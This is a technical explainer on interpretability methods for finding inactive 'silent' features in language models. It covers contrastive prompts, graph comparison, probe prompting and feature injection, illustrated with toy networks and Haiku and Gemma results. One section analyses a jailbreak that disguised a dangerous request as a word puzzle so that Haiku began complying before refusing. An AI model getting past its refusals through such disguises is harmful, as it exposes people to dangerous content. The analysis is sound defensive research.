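The exponent ρ determines whether consistency or size counts for more. Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings, and another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest. With ρ = ½, the consistent feature gets 1 and the other gets 0.25. With ρ = 2, the consistent feature still gets 1 but the other gets 2. The first setting is better for finding a general explanation, and the second for finding a feature that matters a great deal under one wording.

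More prompts also help decide what a candidate represents. Birardi and Paulo describe a Gemma feature that, on the prompt about the state containing Dallas, peaked on the word "is", as if it detected that word. On five further prompts with different content, it fired most strongly on small words such as "the" and "is" just before "capital", and its role was to promote the word "capital". A silent candidate usually has only one activation to interpret, from the second prompt, so the risk of mislabelling it is at least as great.

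*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds two checks for patching: testing the result on families of prompts that the researcher did not use to find it, and patching unrelated states to confirm that they have no similar effect.

### What the researcher must already suspect

A contrastive pair does not remove the need for a hypothesis, because the researcher has to guess which aspect of the prompt matters.

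Guessing a useful second prompt is much easier than picking out the relevant features directly. Researchers could find Haiku's "can't answer" features without suspecting they existed, as long as they suspected that the model treats familiar and unfamiliar names differently. The second prompt was easy to think of because refusing is an obvious alternative to answering. But there may be no obvious prompt to compare when the question is why a model chose one of two near-synonyms.

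Trying every variation of a prompt is impractical. A ten-word prompt has only ten places to change a single word, but a silent feature may need two changes together before it fires. If any number of words can change at once, there are 1,023 ways to choose which ones. Each changed word also needs a replacement, and the wrong choice won't activate the feature. For example, replacing Jordan with another famous player would leave the "can't answer" feature silent. A feature will stay silent on every prompt the researcher tries if its suppressor is active on all of them.

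## How reliable is comparing whole graphs?

Comparing whole graphs can give a researcher a useful shortlist of silent features, but most raw differences between the graphs are noise. *Circuit-Diff* compares graphs from before and after researchers changed one fact in a model. Across 500 such changes, 94.4% of the nodes in the later graph counted as new. After the researchers allowed for how much activations moved on control prompts, 14.0% were left.

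A researcher can already find the features that are active on only one prompt by running a contrastive pair. The graphs add each feature's influence on the output, so the researcher can rank those features without first guessing what they mean.

### Matching the nodes

Two nodes match if they are the same feature at the same token position. Both graphs must therefore come from the same transcoder, because feature 500 in one transcoder is unrelated to feature 500 in another.

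Influence scores also need a common scale to be comparable across graphs. In a standard graph, a node's influence depends partly on how probable each output is. Suppose a feature supplies a tenth of the attribution for "Austin" in two graphs, but the model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.9 on one prompt and 0.3 on the other. The feature's influence is 0.09 in the first graph and 0.03 in the second, although its share of the attribution is the same. *Circuit-Diff* avoids this by tracing back from a single chosen output at full weight, so a node's influence is its share of that output's attribution.

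The next step is to compare activations. If A is the original graph and B is the altered one, then

δ = (activation in B − activation in A) / (the larger of the two).

A feature that goes from 5 to 4 has a δ of −0.2. A node with δ = −1 was active in A and silent in B, and counts as disappeared. A node with δ = +1 was silent in A and active in B, and counts as appeared. The appeared nodes are the silent features of the original run. To rank nodes, the researchers multiply the size of δ by the change in influence:

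score = |δ| × |influence in B − influence in A|

We can apply this ranking to the three-unit network. Let A be the graph for the known name and B the graph for the unknown one, both traced from the answer's score, O.

| Node | Activation in A | Activation in B | δ | Influence in A | Influence in B | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K, "name recognised" | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
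| D, "decline to answer" | 0 | 4 | +1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

D's influence in B is 0.73 because it supplies 8 of the 11 points of weight arriving at O. The comparison therefore ranks D, the silent feature, first. K, which kept D silent, scores 0 because it has no path to the output in either graph. A researcher would learn that D matters but not why it was off. To find that out, they would have to add D to the graph for the known name.

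### Missing nodes without a change of mechanism

Pruning can remove a node whose activation has not changed. Suppose five nodes hold 40%, 25%, 16%, 11% and 8% of the influence in one graph. A cutoff of 80% keeps the top three. In the other graph, the top two nodes hold 50% and 31%, so they reach the cutoff and pruning removes the third. Reading the activations directly from both runs, as δ does, avoids this mistake.

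Thresholds cause a different problem, because a tiny change in a feature's input can make its node disappear. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the feature's pre-activation is 1.01 on one prompt and 0.99 on the other. Its activation falls from 1.01 to 0, so δ is −1, the same as for a feature that a strong inhibitor has shut off.

Feature splitting is harder to deal with. It happens when a transcoder learns several narrow features for what a person would call one concept. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found no feature active on all twelve of the prompts that Haiku completes with "during". Each "during" feature may represent a particular kind of context in which that word is right. A researcher comparing the graphs for two of these prompts would see some "during" features disappear and others appear, even if the model chose the word the same way both times.

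The score does not distinguish the two cases. Suppose the small network had learned two decline features in place of D, one for unknown athletes and one for unknown scientists. Each is at 4 on its own kind of question and lowers the answer's score by 8, so the graphs for an unknown athlete and an unknown scientist have the same shape. The comparison nevertheless shows one decline feature disappearing and another appearing. Both score 0.73, as high as D did when the network switched from answering to declining.

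Ameisen and colleagues found that features seem to become less general as the transcoder gets larger, so a larger dictionary can make two graphs look more different. A smaller dictionary would reduce this splitting but capture less of the model's computation. The researchers work around the problem by grouping related features into supernodes by hand, which is laborious and probably loses information. In the small network, a supernode containing both decline features would have the same activation and influence in both graphs, so the false difference would disappear.

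### Comparing a model with its edited copy

*Circuit-Diff* avoids the need for a second prompt by changing the model instead. It uses MEMIT, a technique that makes small changes to a model's MLP weights to replace one stored fact with another. In its main example, it edits Gemma-2-2B to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then builds graphs for the same prompt in the original and edited models, using the same transcoder for both. Every token position therefore matches between the two graphs.

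They repeated this for 500 facts and counted the nodes that changed. The table gives increases as a share of the edited graph and decreases as a share of the original graph.

| What counts as a change | Increased | Decreased |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any movement in activation | 96.2% | 48.2% |
| Silent in one graph and active in the other | 94.4% | 27.2% |
| Movement larger than the noise floor | 14.0% | 3.2% |

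Nodes active in both graphs make up 72.8% of the original graph but only 5.6% of the edited one, so if these figures describe a typical edit, the edited graph has about 13 times as many nodes. A new location for one tower seems unlikely to need that many features. The transcoder learned its features from the unedited model, so the edited model's unfamiliar activations probably switch on many features that have little to do with the fact.

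#### The noise floor

The noise floor is an estimate of how far activations move when nothing relevant has changed. For each edit, the researchers used neighbourhood prompts, which ask about other subjects with the same relation and original answer, such as another landmark in Paris. The edit should not change the answers to these prompts. The researchers measured how much each activation moved on them, took the 99th percentile as the floor, and kept only the nodes that moved further on the edited prompt.

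The nodes that survive the floor are more likely to matter. Before the floor was applied, nodes that increased were rarer among the most influential nodes than in the graph as a whole. Afterwards, they were two to three times as common among the most influential nodes as expected by chance.

The floor is still rough. The researchers did not systematically tune the percentile, and by construction about 1% of the nodes on the neighbourhood prompts exceed it, which matters when only 3.2% of nodes remain classified as decreased. Each edit also uses a single floor for all features, though their activations can be on different scales. A feature with a small activation and large weights to the output could therefore fall below the floor and still be important.

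#### Damage to the transcoder

The edit also makes the graph a worse description of the model. On 20 edits, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 on the edited prompts. It also fell on their paraphrases but barely changed on neighbourhood prompts. Completeness, a less strict score, fell by only about 0.06. The researchers conclude that error nodes now account for what the transcoder can no longer represent.

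A node may also disappear because the transcoder's features no longer capture a computation that the edited model still carries out, in which case the computation's influence moves to an error node. The researchers tried retraining the transcoder on the edited model, but training stopped after 100 steps because the transcoder's overall accuracy was already as good as before the edit, and the replacement score hardly recovered. The score fell from 0.47 with one edited fact to 0.36 with ten edited at once.

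Running two prompts through an unedited model would not cause this damage, so the 94.4% may be unusually high. But a second prompt changes words as well as facts, which adds differences that an edit avoids.

### Do the flagged nodes matter?

The researchers tested the flagged nodes by patching them in the unedited model. They switched on the nodes that had appeared and measured how much this raised the new answer's score, and they suppressed the nodes that had disappeared and measured how much this lowered the old answer's score. As a baseline, they patched the same number of nodes, choosing those with the most influence on the same answer. The table shows the effect of patching the top 5% together, over 24 edits. Each answer's score is measured relative to the average over the model's vocabulary.

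| Nodes patched | Ranked by the comparison | Ranked by influence alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appeared, no noise floor | +9.98 | +5.90 |
| Appeared, with noise floor | +8.16 | +4.94 |
| Disappeared, no noise floor | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Disappeared, with noise floor | −24.8 | −35.3 |

For appeared nodes, the comparison had about 1.7 times the effect of the influence ranking. For disappeared nodes, it did no better without the floor and clearly worse with it. The influence ranking for disappeared nodes uses only the original graph, so building a second graph gained nothing for these nodes. This makes sense because an ordinary graph already shows the features that support the original answer, while the comparison helps with features that were inactive.

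The comparison does not always beat the influence ranking. In a test on 12 edits without the floor, it did better for appeared nodes on 9 to 11 of them, depending on how many nodes the researchers patched. When they patched nodes one at a time on 8 edits, the influence ranking was ahead in most conditions. The comparison led only for appeared nodes that had passed the floor, and only when the researchers included at least the top 5%. The effects are also somewhat inflated for every method, since the researchers reported each set at its best strength and range of layers.

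They tried five other scores. Four gave the same results, because nearly every flagged node has a δ of exactly 1 or −1, so influence mostly determines the ranking. The only score based purely on edge changes did no better than random. In this test, comparing the graphs' edges added little to comparing their nodes.

The highest-ranked features look relevant. In the Eiffel Tower example, one disappeared feature responds to text about the Louvre, and one appeared feature responds to "in Rome" and similar phrases. Lower on the appeared list are features for Roman antiquity, Romulus and Remus, and the papacy. But the disappeared list also contains features whose strongest examples mention Java, Philadelphia and Jerusalem. These may respond to places in general, and a reader could easily pick out only the features that fit the story.

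The researchers also counted how many of 25 edits each feature appeared in. One French feature appeared only in edits about France, which suggests that it represents knowledge of the country. Another appeared in 12 unrelated edits, at the position and in the layers where MEMIT makes its changes, so it probably reflects the editing process. A researcher comparing prompts could filter features the same way. For example, a feature that appears whenever a name is replaced is unlikely to be specific to unknown names.

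### Features that recur across prompts

Grouping features is the natural way to deal with splitting, and probe prompting automates it. Birardi and Paulo start with the graph for one prompt, such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A language model writes four or five probe prompts about the concepts involved, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". Birardi and Paulo then record where each feature in the graph is most active on these probes.

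Fixed rules then sort the features into roles. A feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes counts as a detector for that word. One that peaks on small words such as "is", just before a particular content word, counts as promoting that word. Others respond to a family of related words, or are active across most of the prompt without a clear peak. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. For the Dallas prompt, the method placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight supernodes, including "Texas" and "Say (Austin)".

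A researcher can match supernodes between graphs as well as individual features, and probably needs to do both. Birardi and Paulo measured the features that two graphs share as a fraction of all the features that appear in at least one of them. The overlap was 0.465 for U.S. states and between 0.286 and 0.364 for books, products and paintings. The state figure probably comes from comparing different states in the same sentence, although Birardi and Paulo describe all of these as comparisons between phrasings of one question. There are 1,225 pairs for the states, which is exactly the number of ways to pair 50 states.

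If two graphs are the same size, an overlap of 0.465 means each contains about 63% of the other's features. More than a third of the features in one state's graph are therefore missing from another's, though the model answers both questions in much the same way. The overlap for states falls from 0.543 in early layers to 0.293 in late ones. The graphs were pruned before the comparison, so some of the missing features may have been active.

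A feature that appears in both graphs can play a different role in each. For U.S. states, 76.6% of shared features belonged to the same supernode in both graphs, and 16.2% moved to a corresponding one. Between the Dallas and Oakland graphs, for instance, 15 features moved from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)". Matching by feature number would count these as unchanged. The remaining 7.3% moved to unrelated supernodes, compared with 39.7% for books. Birardi and Paulo attribute the higher share for books partly to the difficulty of detecting keywords in literary names.

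#### Swapping one answer for another

Birardi and Paulo tested the supernodes with 44,596 swap interventions across four subject areas, including state capitals. They left attention free to change and counted a swap as a success if the model gave the answer for the entity whose supernodes they had amplified. The table shows the success rates.

| Subject | Pairs | All supernodes, default strength | Best combination and strength | Random features | Most influential features |
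| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State capitals | 2,450 | 31.4% | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 6.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 23.5% | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 90 | 4.4% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The supernodes beat both controls everywhere, although for painters the influence test covered only 56 pairs and the difference was not statistically significant. The gap between the default and best settings is large. For each pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of supernodes, searched over a range of strengths if necessary, and kept the best result. They also searched over strengths for the controls, using three random sets per pair but only one influence-ranked set.

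Which features are combined matters more than how many. For state capitals, intervening on the state and capital supernodes succeeded for 43.6% of pairs before the search over strengths, and adding the city supernode lowered this to 31.5%. City features mostly represent what the model has read, and Birardi and Paulo argue that changing them interferes with the answer.

A separate test suggests that the labels are useful. Birardi and Paulo used the Dallas graph, which people had annotated by hand, to try to redirect questions about the other 49 states to Austin. The automatic supernodes worked for 40 states, the human ones for 38, and the human-chosen features with shuffled labels for none. The 100 most influential features worked for 6. In an earlier version of the test, the influential features inherited the automatic labels, so the researchers could try sensible combinations of them. Success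 rates were higher, between 63% and 82% depending on the number of features. The influential features were largely the right ones, but they worked poorly until the researchers could leave some of them out.

Probe prompting starts from features that are active on the original prompt, so it can't find an inactive feature by itself. A researcher can instead apply it to the graph for the second prompt and use the resulting supernodes to check whether a whole group of features was inactive on the original prompt. All the evidence comes from one small model and simple factual questions.

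#### Related methods

*Circuit-Diff* also discusses other recent methods that group or filter nodes but don't directly compare graphs. ADAG, a 2026 method by Arora and colleagues, describes each node by the input tokens that affect it and the outputs it affects, then clusters nodes with similar descriptions. These descriptions could also help match split features between graphs, because they don't depend on feature numbers. Chen and colleagues (2026) score transcoder features using pairs of clean and corrupted prompts and keep the smallest set that preserves the model's behaviour. Their scores rely on gradients, so they may miss suppressors such as K for the same reason attribution patching does.

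### The controls a comparison needs

Paraphrases show how much a graph changes when only the wording changes. Before comparing the Jordan question with the Batkin question, a researcher can compare two phrasings of the Jordan question and treat any feature that appears in only one of the two graphs as suspect. *Circuit-Diff* offers pooling over several phrasings but does not evaluate it. Pooling by supernode would be safer than pooling by feature, since a reworded prompt can activate a different feature in the same supernode.

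Neighbouring prompts keep the wording and change a detail that should not matter. For the Jordan question, these would be questions about other famous athletes, and for the Batkin question, they would be questions about other invented names. A "can't answer" feature should be inactive on nearly all of the famous names and active on nearly all of the invented ones. With enough neighbouring prompts, the researcher can also set a separate noise floor for each feature, which avoids discarding features whose activations are always small.

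Comparing an intervention with random sets of features tests whether its effect is specific to the chosen features. Birardi and Paulo drew the same number of random features from the same layers as the supernodes, but from outside any relevant group. These sets removed the original answer for 83.4% of the pairs of states, compared with 92.8% for the supernodes. For books, the random sets removed it more often than the supernodes did, 88.1% against 64.4%. So even if switching on the "can't answer" features makes Haiku stop saying "Basketball", random features might well do the same. It would be more informative if Haiku declined to answer and random sets rarely made it do so.

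The controls should also get the same search over strengths as the supernodes, because the search itself can raise success rates. For company founders, it raised the success rate of random features from 1.5% to 7.6%. An equally large set of the most influential features is a tougher second baseline, because it matched or beat the comparison for the disappeared nodes.

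## What does switching on an absent feature show?

Switching on an inactive feature shows what the model would have done on the same prompt if that feature had fired. If the output changes when the feature is set to a strength it normally reaches, its inactivity affected the original output. The experiment does not explain why the feature was inactive, and a change that appears only at an abnormally high strength may have little to do with the original run.

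Researchers usually run an injection like this after using a contrastive pair or comparing graphs, because both methods produce candidate features without proving that any of them affects the output.

### Setting up an injection

In *circuit-tracer*, the researcher specifies each change by layer, token position, feature number and new activation. One example sets feature 3829 in layer 8 to 5.0 at position 3 of the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, and the library then recomputes the output.

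Researchers often inject a group of related features, because transcoders tend to split one concept among several. The size of the group affects how strong the intervention must be. On the acronym prompt that ends in "DAG", Ameisen and colleagues tried to weaken the answer by reversing the sign of one group at a time. The group that promoted an A in second place contained one feature, while the matching group for the letter D had six. Reversing the single feature had only a minor effect, and they needed a reversal five times as strong to see a clear one.

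Whether an injection works can depend on the token position. When Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it often activates features for a possible final word, such as "rabbit", at the line break before the second line. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature from another poem at each token position in turn, and only the intervention at the line break had any effect. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases.

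A researcher can set the strength of an intervention on an active feature by multiplying its activation by some factor. This doesn't work for an inactive feature, whose activation is zero, so the natural choice is its activation on the second prompt.

The researcher also has to decide whether to freeze attention patterns. The graph assumes they are fixed, so freezing them suits a test of one of its edges. But an injected feature may work by changing where the model attends, as the "unknown" feature in Gemma does, and freezing removes that part of its effect. Running the experiment both ways shows how much of the effect depends on changes in attention.

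### Constrained patching

A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so researchers can add its contribution in more than one way. Adding it at every layer while the model runs can count the same effect twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature in layer 1 adds one unit to the output of layer 2 and one to the output of layer 3. In the original model, layer 3 may produce its unit because it reads the extra unit from layer 2. If so, adding a unit at layer 2 and letting the model run already raises layer 3's output by one, and adding the feature's unit at layer 3 as well brings the increase to two.

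Constrained patching avoids counting the injected feature's effects twice by holding the MLP outputs over the chosen range of layers at precomputed values that already include the feature's contribution. Layers inside the range therefore can't react to the injection. After the last layer in the range, the original model computes as usual.

However, the result depends on where the range of layers ends. If it ends too late, it covers the features that would have carried the effect to the output. On the acronym prompt, the features for "Analytics" act mostly through later features in layers 13 and above. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of changing them to level off before layer 13 and to shrink as the range extended further. In their case studies, they typically try several end layers and use the one with the largest effect, so the published effects are closer to a maximum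 than to an average.

The result can also differ between constrained and iterative patching, because iterative patching includes how features within the patched layer range respond to the injection. Studies that report an injection should therefore say which method they used.

### Would the feature have mattered, and why was it off?

The version of the small network with two decline features can be used to answer both questions. One feature, D = max(0, 4 − 5K), fires on unrecognised names, and the other, R = 3Q, fires on private questions. The network answers if the answer's score, O = 3 − 2D − 2R, is above zero. On an ordinary question about a known person (K = 1, Q = 0), both features are inactive and O is 3, so the network answers.

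| Change to this run | D | R | O |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Inject D at 4 | 4 | 0 | −5 |
| Inject R at 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Ablate K | 4 | 0 | −5 |
| Ablate K and hold D at 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Injecting either decline feature stops the network from answering, so the answer depended on both being inactive. The two injections look alike, even though K was suppressing D and nothing was promoting R. Ablating K distinguishes the two features, because D then fires while R stays at zero. In the last row, ablating K while holding D at zero changes nothing, so K affects the answer only through D.

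Injecting D therefore can't replace testing K's effect on D, because it sets D's activation directly and bypasses everything that normally determines it. It also switches D on while K is active. This is harmless here, but in a real model other features might respond to the unusual combination.

A failed injection is harder to read. Suppose an "unknown name" feature, U = max(0, 1 − K), promotes D, and K also suppresses D directly:

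D = max(0, 4U − 5K)

If the researcher injects U at 1 on the known name, D's pre-activation is 4 − 5 = −1, so D stays off and O does not change. This shows that U did not need to be inactive for this answer, because K alone was enough to keep D off. But U still matters for declining, since it is the only thing that switches D on for an unknown name. The same may be true of Haiku's "unknown name" features, which apparently did not produce a refusal on the Jordan question.

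#### A test that can hardly fail

The test of K on D has its own weakness, because it largely repeats the calculation behind the graph. With attention frozen, K's direct effect on D's pre-activation is a product of fixed weights, the same product that gave the edge in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues point out that an experiment will almost always confirm such an edge, and is certain to if the patched range ends at the target feature's own layer. If a researcher ablates K this way and sees D's pre-activation rise by 5, the result adds little evidence for the edge.

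The later steps are a real test. If the graph implies that K suppresses D and that D lowers the answer's score, switching on K is almost guaranteed to suppress D, so the researcher learns mainly from whether the score then changes as the graph implies. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's actual output as their most important evidence. Ending the range some layers before D also makes the first step harder to pass, because the original model's layers then help determine what reaches D.

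### How strong is too strong?

In the small network, D never exceeds 4 on any input because K is never below 0. Injecting D at 20 gives O = 3 − 40 = −37. This follows from D's weight of −2, which a researcher could have read without running the network, and the original run was never near a state with D at 20.

A high strength can also make an unimportant feature look like a cause. Suppose the network also has a feature V that responds to unusual spellings, has an activation that never exceeds 2, and has a weight of −0.5 to the answer. Injecting V at 2 lowers O from 3 to 2, and the network still answers. Injecting it at 20 lowers O to −7, and the network declines. A researcher who tried only 20 would wrongly conclude that the network answered because V was inactive.

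One way to separate the two features is to divide the strength at which the output changes by the feature's natural activation. D makes the network decline once it passes 1.5, about 0.4 of its natural value of 4. V has to pass 6, three times its maximum. The feature's inactivity could explain the answer on its own if the ratio is below 1, but not if it is above 1.

In Haiku, the ratio of injected to natural activation is often above 1. Lindsey and colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, suppressed the antonym features, and injected synonym features that they had found on an English prompt. Haiku gave a synonym in the right language each time. However, the output changed only when the injection reached about four times the features' activation on the synonym prompt, and the researchers used six times. They also replaced the Texas features in the Dallas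 prompt with those of other places. Injecting the California features made Haiku answer "Sacramento", but places that were not U.S. states needed a stronger injection, perhaps because their features fit less naturally into the rest of the computation.

Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of strengths "somewhat ad-hoc", and they often inject silent features at activations well above their usual range. Like Lindsey and colleagues, they suspect that the features they change capture only part of the mechanism. For example, related features they did not inject would stay off, and features that support the original answer would stay on. If they are right, which is plausible, a ratio of 4 for one group of features is compatible with the silence of the whole concept being decisive. A ratio of 4 is still weaker evidence than a ratio below 1, because V would also pass at a high enough strength.

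#### Controls for an injection

The most informative design reports the output at several strengths, including the natural one, for both the injected features and random ones. The random features should match the injected ones in number, layer, position, and the size of the change they make to the residual stream. Size needs matching because two features at the same activation can write vectors of very different lengths. The injection should count as a success only if the model declines to answer, since random features can also displace the original answer, as they did in Birardi and Paulo's swaps.

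Features on the same subject are a stricter control than random ones. If switching on a broad feature for the subject works as well as switching on the candidate, the candidate's specific meaning does not explain the effect.

### A refusal that failed to start

Lindsey and colleagues injected a real silent feature when they studied a jailbreak. The prompt disguised a request for dangerous instructions as a word puzzle. Haiku solved the puzzle, began to comply, and refused only at the start of the next sentence. When the researchers made the same request directly, Haiku refused at once.

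Graphs for the first few words after the puzzle's solution showed simple copying and grammar but no strong path toward a refusal, and could not explain why the refusal had not started. The researchers therefore took the direct request as a baseline and looked for features related to harmful requests or refusals at the point where Haiku wrote the solution. Two plausible candidates were active there, but only at about 30% and 10% of their maximum on the direct request, so part of the explanation was that these features were only weakly active.

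By this point Haiku was representing the dangerous subject and, separately, the user's request for instructions. The researchers guessed that it had not yet combined the two. More specific features, which respond to a request to make the dangerous item, were inactive on the solution word. They became active a few words later, once Haiku had restated the request in its own words.

The researchers injected one of the specific features at the solution word, at ten times its activation on the later word. Features for harmful requests switched on, and Haiku could refuse immediately. The refusal appeared only when attention patterns could change, so with the patterns frozen, the same injection would have suggested that the feature's inactivity did not matter.

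They also tried injecting early features that respond to the dangerous subject in general. At a range of strengths, these never made refusal the most likely output. They raised the probability of refusing from negligible to at most 6%, although the injection could also lead Haiku to refuse before the next sentence. This control suggests that the specific combination mattered, and that strongly activating features for the same subject was not enough.

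The weak point of this experiment is the injection strength of ten. When the specific features later fired without any intervention, at about 80% of their level on the direct request, Haiku had only about a 5% chance of breaking off to refuse at that point. The two situations are not equivalent, because Haiku was already in the middle of a sentence by then, which seems to have held the refusal back. Still, the natural case provides no evidence that the feature at its ordinary strength would have stopped Haiku. The injection shows that the specific feature can lead to a refusal, but it remains unclear whether the feature's inactivity was enough to explain the delay.

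The injection also doesn't test why the feature was inactive. The researchers suspect that attention heads failed to combine the subject with the request for instructions. Testing this would require intervening on those heads, just as explaining why D is inactive requires intervening on K.

Freezing attention reversed the result of another experiment on the same prompt. Haiku began its late refusal with "However", and features for the start of a new sentence promoted that word. When the researchers set these features to zero and froze attention, Haiku mostly skipped "However" and refused directly. When they let attention change, Haiku kept complying. The features seemed to affect only the wording of the refusal when attention was frozen, but the refusal seemed to depend on them when attention could change.

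### Copying a famous name's features onto an invented one

The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* reports injecting features at several strengths in an open base model, using *circuit-tracer*. It is one author's unreviewed work and covers only three pairs of names. Because the base model has no default refusal, the post can't test the circuit in which known-name features suppress "can't answer" features, but it does show how much an injection's effect depends on its strength.

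In one experiment, 4,697 features were active on the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" but not on the same sentence about Michael Batkin. These features were then switched on in the Batkin prompt at multiples of their activation in the Jordan prompt.

| Strength | Probability of "basketball" | Most likely word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No injection | 3.4% | golf (12.1%) |
| 1× | 8.7% | golf (14.4%) |
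| 2× | 12.5% | basketball (12.5%) |
| 5× | 1.6% | course (28.3%) |
| 10× | 0.6% | course (23.3%) |

At double strength, "basketball" became the most likely word. At five times, its probability was lower than with no injection, and the model favoured a word unrelated to Jordan. A researcher who had tried only the higher strengths would have concluded that these features make "basketball" less likely. The useful range ends somewhere between two and five times, but the experiment included no strengths in between.

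The author concludes that features for recognising a name are enough to make the model invent a fact, but the evidence supports a weaker claim. The 4,697 features are all those that were active for Jordan and not for Batkin, so they presumably include features for basketball as well as any feature for familiar names. Copying all of them could raise "basketball" without making the model treat Batkin as familiar. The effect is also small. The model gives "basketball" a probability of 72.8% for Jordan, and injecting the features at their natural strength closed about 8% of the gap in that probability between the two prompts.

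The safe range also varied between prompts, so a strength that works on one prompt may break the computation on another. When the same method was used in Arabic, the probability of the word for "ball" rose from 18.7% to 28.0% at natural strength, then fell to 5.2% at double strength and 0.7% at triple strength, where the output included German and Spanish words for "against". The Arabic features for the Eiffel Tower still worked at double strength on an invented tower, although they promoted Dubai, which is where the model places the Eiffel Tower in Arabic.

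Measuring a single token can also make a successful injection look like a failure. Injecting Barack Obama's features into an Arabic sentence about an invented president lowered the tracked token's probability from 31.7% to 2.9%, but the most likely continuation became "United States", which is correct for Obama.

#### What the random control shows

The post reports random controls for ablation but not for injection. Ablating the 4,697 features on the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 points, from 72.8% to 42.3%. Ablating 4,697 random features lowered it by an average of 29.2 points. The author concludes that removing so many features disrupts the model in general and that the effect is not specific to Jordan.

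The random control may be weaker than it looks. Ablating an inactive feature has no effect, so a random set that lowers the probability by 29 points must consist largely of active features. The post reports 5,804 active features on the Jordan prompt. If both counts use the same definition, any 4,697 of these must include at least 3,590 of the Jordan-only features. The two sets would then overlap by more than three quarters, so similar results would be unsurprising.

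The author also tried a smaller group of 106 features that were active for Jordan, Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of the invented names. Ablating them lowered the probability of the right answer by only 1.8%, while ablating 535 random features lowered it by 7.0% on average. The random set was five times as large, so this comparison is not decisive either. The author suspects that Gemma spreads recognition over thousands of features, but also considers it possible that the per-layer transcoders miss a compact mechanism that cross-layer transcoders would find. The post does not identify any single feature whose inactivity explains why the model fails to say "basketball" for Batkin.

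A more useful random control for the injection itself would be to switch on 4,697 random features that were silent on the Batkin prompt, at one and two times typical activations, and record the probability of "basketball". If the probability stayed near 3.4%, the rise to 12.5% would be specific to Jordan's features.

### How far the prediction carries through the layers

Researchers inject features into the original model, so any change in output occurs in that model. The explanation of how the injected feature caused the change is less certain, because it relies on the local replacement model, which may respond differently to the same injection.

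Ameisen and colleagues measured this in their 18-layer research model. They perturbed both models at a single token position, with attention frozen, and compared the resulting changes at every later layer. They perturbed along a feature's encoder vector, in a random direction, or by changing an upstream feature. They consider the last closest to what the model would normally encounter.

One layer later, where the cosine similarity was about 0.8, the normalised squared error was about 0.4. Rescaling one of two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.8 can't bring this error below 0.36. If the averages are representative, the models at this point differ mostly in the direction of the change and hardly in its size.

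Over further layers, the predicted direction gradually becomes less accurate, but the predicted size becomes very inaccurate, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the original model renormalises its residual stream after a change, while the local replacement model keeps the normalisation values from the unperturbed run. Per-layer transcoders did not solve the problem. They predicted the direction about as accurately, and their error was smaller after one layer but grew slightly faster in the largest versions.

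The distance from a silent feature to the output therefore matters. A feature in one of the last layers has few steps left, so its weight to the output may predict the effect of switching it on fairly well. For a feature in the middle of the model, a calculation like D's 4 × −2 = −8 is a guess about the size of the effect, and only an injection into the original model can measure it. Tests of suppression have the same limit. The graph is a less reliable guide to how K keeps D off if K is many layers before D than if they are in neighbouring layers.

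A feature's label can also mislead researchers about what injecting it will do. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and tested it on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. Earlier research had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it. One of the transcoder's most influential features seemed to do the same, since in ordinary text it fired on later years in lists of dates. But its direct effect on the output hardly depended on the starting year. It favoured numbers above about 60, so it could promote 62 even when the starting year ended in 90.

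The reason is unclear, but Goodfire suggests that the direct effect measures one feature in isolation, while the text examples come from the full model with all its features interacting. An injection also switches on a feature without the others that usually activate with it. A researcher who injected this feature because of its label would expect a later year, but would probably see a push toward large numbers regardless of when the war began.

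## Can silent features be found without a second prompt?

Researchers can find some silent features without a second prompt, but there is little evidence that this works in language models. They can ablate active features and see which silent ones switch on, but this fails when two features suppress the same one. They can also read inhibitory connections from the weights, though the weights contain many connections that have no useful effect. A third method is to study one unit over many other inputs, but the best evidence for it comes from image classifiers.

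### Ablating active features one at a time

Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for silent features that are only "one ablation away" from being active, but they report no test of this.

The researcher would run the model on the prompt, ablate the active features one at a time, recompute the later features after each ablation, and list every silent feature that switches on. In the three-unit network, where D = max(0, 4 − 5K) and O = 3 − 2D, the known name has two active sources, the token and K. Ablating the token leaves D's pre-activation at −5, so D stays off. Ablating K switches D on at 4. The search therefore finds D, its suppressor, and the counterfactual activation needed to attribute any of the output to D's silence.

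The search takes about one run per active feature. A ten-token Haiku prompt has about 2,350 active features, so it needs about 2,350 runs, roughly as many as the backward passes that build the graph. Each run checks all 300 million silent features at once.

Many of the features that switch on after an ablation will not matter. Nearly every pair of features has some weight between them, so each ablation slightly changes the input to a huge number of silent features, and those just below their thresholds may start to fire weakly. To filter these out, the researcher can inject each feature into the original run at its new activation and keep only those that change the output. The ablation step is still needed because injection alone would keep some irrelevant features. For example, switching on a "Copenhagen" feature would stop Haiku from answering "Basketball", but no ablation on the Jordan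 question is likely to switch that feature on.

An ordinary attribution graph can suggest which features to ablate first. The image generator graphs in *DifFRACT* contain suppressors, which are active features whose negative edges inhibit a competing concept. Replacing one concept with another required changing both the original concept's features and the features that suppressed the replacement.

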